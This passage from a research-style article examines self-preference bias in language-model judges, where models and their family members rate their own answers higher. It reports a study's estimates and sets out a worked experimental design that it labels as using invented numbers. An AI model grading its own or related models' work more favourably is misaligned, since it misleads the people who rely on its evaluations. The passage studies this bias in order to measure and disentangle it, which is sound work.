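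Self-recognition from the text is still possible, because the name would add nothing for a judge that already knew which answer was its own or that didn't know its own name. The outside judges also saw the names, and if they ranked Claude Opus 5's answers higher because of its reputation, the measured bias would fall even if Opus ranked its own answers the same way. The experiment used only true names, so it can't show whether a judge would also rank another model's answer higher if it were labeled with the judge's name.

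The comparison between families is more informative. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it can't show by itself whether the other family member has the same preference.

Combining it with the main result gives an estimate. Let $E$ be the advantage an answer gets from its own model, compared with the six judges from other families, and let $S$ be its advantage from the other model in the family. The main measure includes that relative among the seven outside judges, so

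$$E-\frac{S}{7}=1.22,\qquad \frac{E+S}{2}=1.27.$$

Solving these gives $E\approx1.39$ and $S\approx1.16$. If both averages give the judges and questions equal weight, a relative's preference for the author's text is more than four-fifths as large as the author's own. This counts against any explanation in which a judge must distinguish its own text from its relative's. Style matching, reward-model inheritance and training-data overlap all predict a large family preference. So does a looser form of self-recognition, in which a judge also identifies its relative's text as its own.

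Length is a less convincing explanation. Doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places on average, but models favored their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual. In a second task, which used simulated consultations based on 200 patient cases, longer text was instead associated with more self-preference. The average self-preference in that task was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

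Ansari and colleagues reported these results before the physician review was complete, so some of the bias could reflect medical merits that a model and its relative detect but the other judges do not.

### Models with a known training history

Testing the last three rows of the prediction table requires control over training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is a useful precedent, although it studied cognitive biases rather than judging. It trained each of two pretrained models on both models' instruction data. If the 32 biases it measured followed the data, instruction tuning would be the likely source, and if they followed the base model, pretraining would be.

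Some developers have also changed individual parts of post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared models trained on preference labels from different LLM judges. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to another base model but also changed the instruction data, so the base model wasn't the only difference.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model would suit a study of LLM judges because outsiders can inspect each training stage, but its preference stage mixes two of the proposed causes. In half of the preference pairs, Qwen 3 32B wrote one answer and a far smaller model wrote the other, and no judge compared the two (*How Language Models Learn Taste*, 2026). In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).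 Olmo could therefore learn Qwen's style from the text and GPT-4.1's preferences from the choices.

Replacing the whole preference dataset would change both the answers and the preferences. A researcher could change only the preferences by keeping the same pairs of answers and using a different judge or reward model to choose between them.

The order of training also matters, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. A single training sequence can't separate a stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences, some with stages left out or reversed.

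### A worked design with invented numbers

The crossed reward-model test and the matched student models from earlier sections each change one factor. Changing several factors in the same experiment can show whether their effects are additive. All the results below are invented.

Suppose a laboratory uses two base models, two sets of example answers written by unrelated generators, and two reward models. It trains two models for each of the eight combinations, using different random seeds, for a total of 16 models.

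Each of 16 models answers 500 questions, and an unrelated model paraphrases all the answers. All 16 models then grade the original and paraphrased versions of every answer from 1 to 10, once without a label, once labeled as their own, and once labeled as another model's. Some labels are therefore true and others false. The total is 16 × 16 × 500 × 2 × 3 = 768,000 scores.

The laboratory starts with two models that share none of the three ingredients. On the original, unlabeled answers, their difference of differences is 0.80. If both judges contribute equally, each gives its own answers 0.40 extra points.

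It then repeats the calculation for two models that share only their example answers. Each judge favors its own answers over the other's by 0.28 points, so sharing the examples must have raised the other model's score by 0.12 points. By the same method, sharing only the reward model raises the score by 0.06 points, and sharing only the base model raises it by 0.02.

Sharing both the examples and the reward model has an effect of 0.30, although the separate effects add up to only 0.18. The remaining 0.12 appears only when both are shared. For instance, the examples might teach a model to end with a summary, and a reward model that scores summaries highly might then strengthen that habit. The same reward model has little effect on a model that never writes summaries.

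Doing the same calculations with the paraphrased answers completes the table.

| Source of extra credit | Original answers | Paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Same example answers | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Same reward model | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Examples and reward model together | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Same copy of the model | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.16 |

There is no unique way to divide the joint effect of 0.12 points between the shared examples and the reward model. If one adds the examples first, their share of the total effect is 0.12 points and the reward model's is 0.18. If one adds the reward model first, its share is 0.06 and the examples' is 0.24. Splitting the joint effect evenly would give 0.18 to the examples and 0.12 to the reward model, but this is only a convention, so it is better to report the joint effect separately.

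The 0.08 for the same copy may come partly or entirely from style matching, because random differences in training can give two copies slightly different styles. The total effect of self-recognition could also be larger than 0.08, since a judge may mistake another copy's answers for its own.

Paraphrasing removes 0.24 of the 0.40 points. All the judges grade the same paraphrases, so a loss of quality that they all notice equally cancels out. This drop could still come from style matching, self-recognition or both, and the labels help distinguish the two.

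If every answer has the same label and the judge believes it, the judge can't give its own answers extra credit for being its own. Suppose the shift on the original answers is then 0.33, whether all the labels say "own" or all say "another model". Self-recognition would account for the missing 0.07. If the shift on the paraphrases stays at 0.16 with or without these labels, the 0.40 points divide as follows:

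- 0.17 from style, without the judge attributing the answer to itself
- 0.07 from self-recognition that depends on style
- 0.16 from whatever remains after paraphrasing, such as shared opinions or errors

Paraphrasing alone would have credited the whole 0.24 to style.

These figures break down the extra credit by how it reaches the score, and the table breaks it down by which shared ingredient it comes from, so the two can't be added together. Paraphrasing removes 0.08 of the 0.12 points from shared examples, so those 0.08 points come from training-data overlap and reach the score through presentation. Adding them to the 0.17 points for style could count the same points twice.

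The labels can have a much larger effect than unprompted recognition. If the shift were 0.70 with true labels on all the original answers and −0.04 with false ones, the labels would move it by 0.37 in either direction, compared with the 0.07 that self-recognition contributed without them.

Labels can also leave no single way to divide the shift among the mechanisms. Suppose the shift is 0.37 when every answer has the "own" label and 0.29 when every answer has the "another model" label. Self-recognition would then account for either 0.03 or 0.11 points, depending on the label used to block it. The laboratory should report both figures. In a separate session, it should also ask the judges who wrote the labeled answers, because a label that a judge doesn't believe can't block recognition.

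More questions would make the scores more precise but wouldn't remove random differences between training runs. With only 16 runs, the 0.02 for the base model could easily be noise, and the laboratory would need to train more copies to find out.

It would also need expert scores or questions with checkable answers, to test whether the 0.40-point shift is just as large for poor answers.
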